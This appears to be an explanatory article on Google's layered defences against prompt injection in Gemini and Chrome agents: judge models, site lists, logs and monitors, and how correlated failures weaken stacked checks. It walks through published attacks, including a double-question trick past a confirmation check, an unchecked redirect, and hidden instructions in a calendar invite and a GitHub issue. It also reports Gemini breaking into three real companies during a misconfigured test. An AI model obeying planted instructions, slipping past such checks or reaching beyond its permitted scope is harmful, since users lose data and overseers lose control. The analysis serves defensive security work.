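The Action Safety Agent has a close predecessor in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that approves or rejects each action the browser agent proposes. Google based it partly on the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. Like Meta's AlignmentCheck, the critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the untrusted content.

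The Action Safety Agent also receives the steps taken so far, which should help it judge an action that makes sense only in context, such as opening a second account page to find a missing statement. But if the record of those steps includes text from emails or web pages, an attacker's text can reach the judge as well as the planner. Google doesn't say whether it removes such text. It also doesn't say what happens when a judge takes too long to answer, which matters because hostile text can stall guard models.

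Chrome's design also limits which sites can exchange data. For each task, the browser keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. In the electricity task, the utility company's site would be on the second list and a site comparing rate plans on the first. The site serving an unrelated advertisement would be on neither, so the model would never receive the ad. Data can go only to sites on the second list. The planner can propose a new site, but a check that doesn't read web content must approve it. Parker says that Chrome started with a simpler version that tracks only the second list. The November 2026 account of Gemini doesn't mention such lists, although Gemini's link rules may provide some of the same protection.

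### Logs, alerts and repairs

These layers are all preventive, so an operator also needs a way to detect and investigate attacks that get past them. Díaz and colleagues recommend logging the agent's inputs, the tools it calls, their arguments and outputs, and where possible its intermediate reasoning. With such a log, an investigator could find the email that contained the instruction, the tool call that followed and the address that received the data.

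Chrome shows users a running log of the agent's steps and lets them stop the agent, but a person is unlikely to find an attack this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by the organisers of the Gray Swan contest described earlier (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), describes such logs as too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, log-monitoring software that Google has released to selected customers. A statistical scan that needs little computing power covers all activity and picks out unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions and sends the security team an explanation. In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has fetched the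 whole catalogue. No single request breaks a rule, so a check on individual actions could easily miss the pattern. But the software analyses actions the agent has already taken, so the user may already have part of the catalogue by the time anyone gets an alert.

An alert can also follow a fixed rule. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. The agent signs every change it makes to the refund database with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches, and a background audit raises an alert. The signature wouldn't help if a hijacked agent entered the $10,000 refund, because the agent would sign that too. A fixed limit on refunds has to block that attack before the money is paid.

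Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes another Google product. Before each tool call runs, a language model compares it with the user's request and with company rules written in plain English. The system logs the model's verdict and explanation. Google warns that verdicts may vary and suggests a trial period in which the system records verdicts without blocking anything.

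Once someone has found an attack, the next step is to revoke the agent's access, which prevents further theft but can't recall messages the agent has already sent. Díaz and colleagues say users must be able to inspect and revoke any authority they have given an agent. Gemini's users can stop a browser session and clear its saved logins. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that, for companies, Google now keeps agents' credentials in a central vault and is testing a way for agents to identify themselves without permanent keys.

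Google's last step is to make the same attack harder to repeat. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a single catalogue of attacks from Google's red teams, automated attack software, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, and software generates variants of it. Google trains its classifiers on some of the variants and keeps others for testing. Changing a fixed rule is faster than retraining a classifier, so engineers can block a known pattern during the retraining. They then run simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence.

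### How much Google detects, and how fast

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) names three useful measures for monitoring agents inside Google: the share of activity monitored, the share of bad behaviour caught, and the time to respond. It gives no values for them, either for Google's internal agents or for the live monitor on Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer background tasks.

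A defence's speed may matter as much as its accuracy. Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, says in IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI* that an attacking agent may reach its goal before an analyst opens the alert. If the agent has already made a payment or sent an email, the alert is mainly useful for limiting further damage.

An incident in 2026 shows how slow detection can be, although it involved neither Gemini's consumer product nor a prompt injection. In May, the security firm Irregular was testing Gemini's hacking abilities on a network of fictional companies when the model got into the systems of three real ones. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes this to an apparently misconfigured test that gave the model internet access. A report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială,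 Gemini, a spart securitatea*, adds that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details from public code in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time. Irregular told Google only at the end of July, after it had discovered a similar breach by an OpenAI model.

### What an extra layer is worth

As with the stacked detectors, miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, then

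0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that people who recommend layers rarely calculate what one is worth.

Now suppose an attack that beats the first layer also beats each later one 80% of the time. Then

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064

and 6.4% get through, 64 times as many. Each layer may still miss only 10% of attacks when tested alone, so separate tests wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding more layers of the same kind is a poor remedy. At 80% overlap, it would take 22 layers to get down to 0.1%.

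Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between checks on agents' actions. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules and several language models acting as judges, tested on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
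| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One of the models missed 59 actions. The rules missed 7 of those, about as many as chance would predict, and the other model missed 29 of them.

Models have similar blind spots partly because they learn from similar text and interpret an action in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes when they come from the same developer, have the same architecture, or are individually more accurate. Using a second judge from another company may not help much, since Yang found nearly as much overlap across developers. Some of the overlap also occurs because some cases are harder than others, which accounts for between a third and two thirds of the extra overlap, depending on how Yang estimated it.

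A well-written email might cause both a classifier and the planner to treat sending billing details to a "verification service" as routine, but a fixed rule on links depends on the service's address, which the wording doesn't change. To get past that rule too, the attacker needs a second, unrelated weakness, such as the permitted site that forwarded data in EchoLeak.

Yang's numbers are too small to prove that rules and models fail independently, and nobody revised the actions to get past both. The rules missed 52.9% of cloud and database actions, which they weren't written for. A rule that misses half of the actions is of little use, even if it fails independently of a model. Improving one layer may not improve the whole defence either. Extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the combined judges already stopped every additional action they caught.

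Counting Gemini's layers also overstates its protection, because few attacks have to get past all of them. Suppose the planted email only makes Gemini tell the user that the heat pump is fine and the meter is faulty. This involves no command, link or purchase, so the only defences are the classifiers and the model's own checks, which both depend on recognising hostile text. An attack that steals data through a link also has to get past the link rules, and one that switches the household's rate plan has to get past the Action Safety Agent and perhaps obtain the user's confirmation. Confirmation differs from the other layers because it relies on a person's judgement, though people grow careless when the requests are frequent.

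False alarms also add up across layers. If three layers each wrongly and independently stop 1% of harmless actions, together they stop about 3%. Policy Guardian's feedback to the planner should reduce the disruption, because a wrongly blocked command need not end the task.

### Flaws that researchers found in Gemini

Outside researchers published several attacks on Gemini in 2026. The attacks with known dates all came before the November description, so they tested earlier versions of Gemini's defence layers.

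SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Gemini's voice assistant through ordinary phone messages. When the user asked Gemini to read out notifications, instructions in a message entered the conversation. Google had already added a check on powerful actions, which apparently tested whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question. The attack made Gemini ask two questions in one reply, and the user noticed only the harmless one. When the user said yes, the check treated it as agreement to the other. This let the researchers open a smart window and plant a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes the weakness as a gap between what the user perceives and what the security check evaluates.

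They also got past a rule that stopped Gemini from opening links Safe Browsing didn't consider safe. Many ordinary websites passed that check, and Gemini followed a redirect from one of them without checking where it led. In the demonstration, the redirect started a video call that streamed from the victim's phone. Copilot's list of allowed sites had a similar weakness.

SafeBreach reported the attacks in August 2025. Three months later, Google confirmed that an improved content classifier stopped them. This improved the probabilistic layer, but SafeBreach doesn't report any change to the confirmation check or the link rule that had failed. If neither has changed, a message that gets past the new classifier might still exploit them.

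The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the invited user asked Gemini about their meetings, it wrote a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. Google has fixed the flaw. A rule on outbound links wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the data stayed inside Google Calendar. The Action Safety Agent should be better suited to it, since creating an event doesn't fit a question about meetings, but nobody has published a test.

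A fixed rule failed in one of Google's tools for programmers. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on the software that runs Gemini's command-line agent automatically on GitHub projects. An injection in a public issue exploited a broken list of permitted tools and a leaked credentials file, giving the researchers permission to edit an entire Google Cloud project.

### What Google hasn't published

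Before launch, Google's red teams hid injections in documents, emails and web pages and tried to make Gemini leak data, skip confirmations or misuse its sandbox. Google gives no success rate for these attacks, for the whole system or for any layer. It also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the layers interrupt, or how often the same attack gets past several layers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the combined miss rate is closer to the 0.1% or the 6.4% in the example above.

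Parker says that Chrome's engineers use attack success rates to judge each change, and Gavish describes tests with and without a defence, but neither gives the results.

In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The contest tested the models without Google's product defences, gave attackers more information than they would normally have, and used a Gemini model that Google has since replaced several times. There is less public evidence about the newer products. In *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks*, the security vendor Adversa AI describes Gemini Spark's planning as not independently red-teamed.
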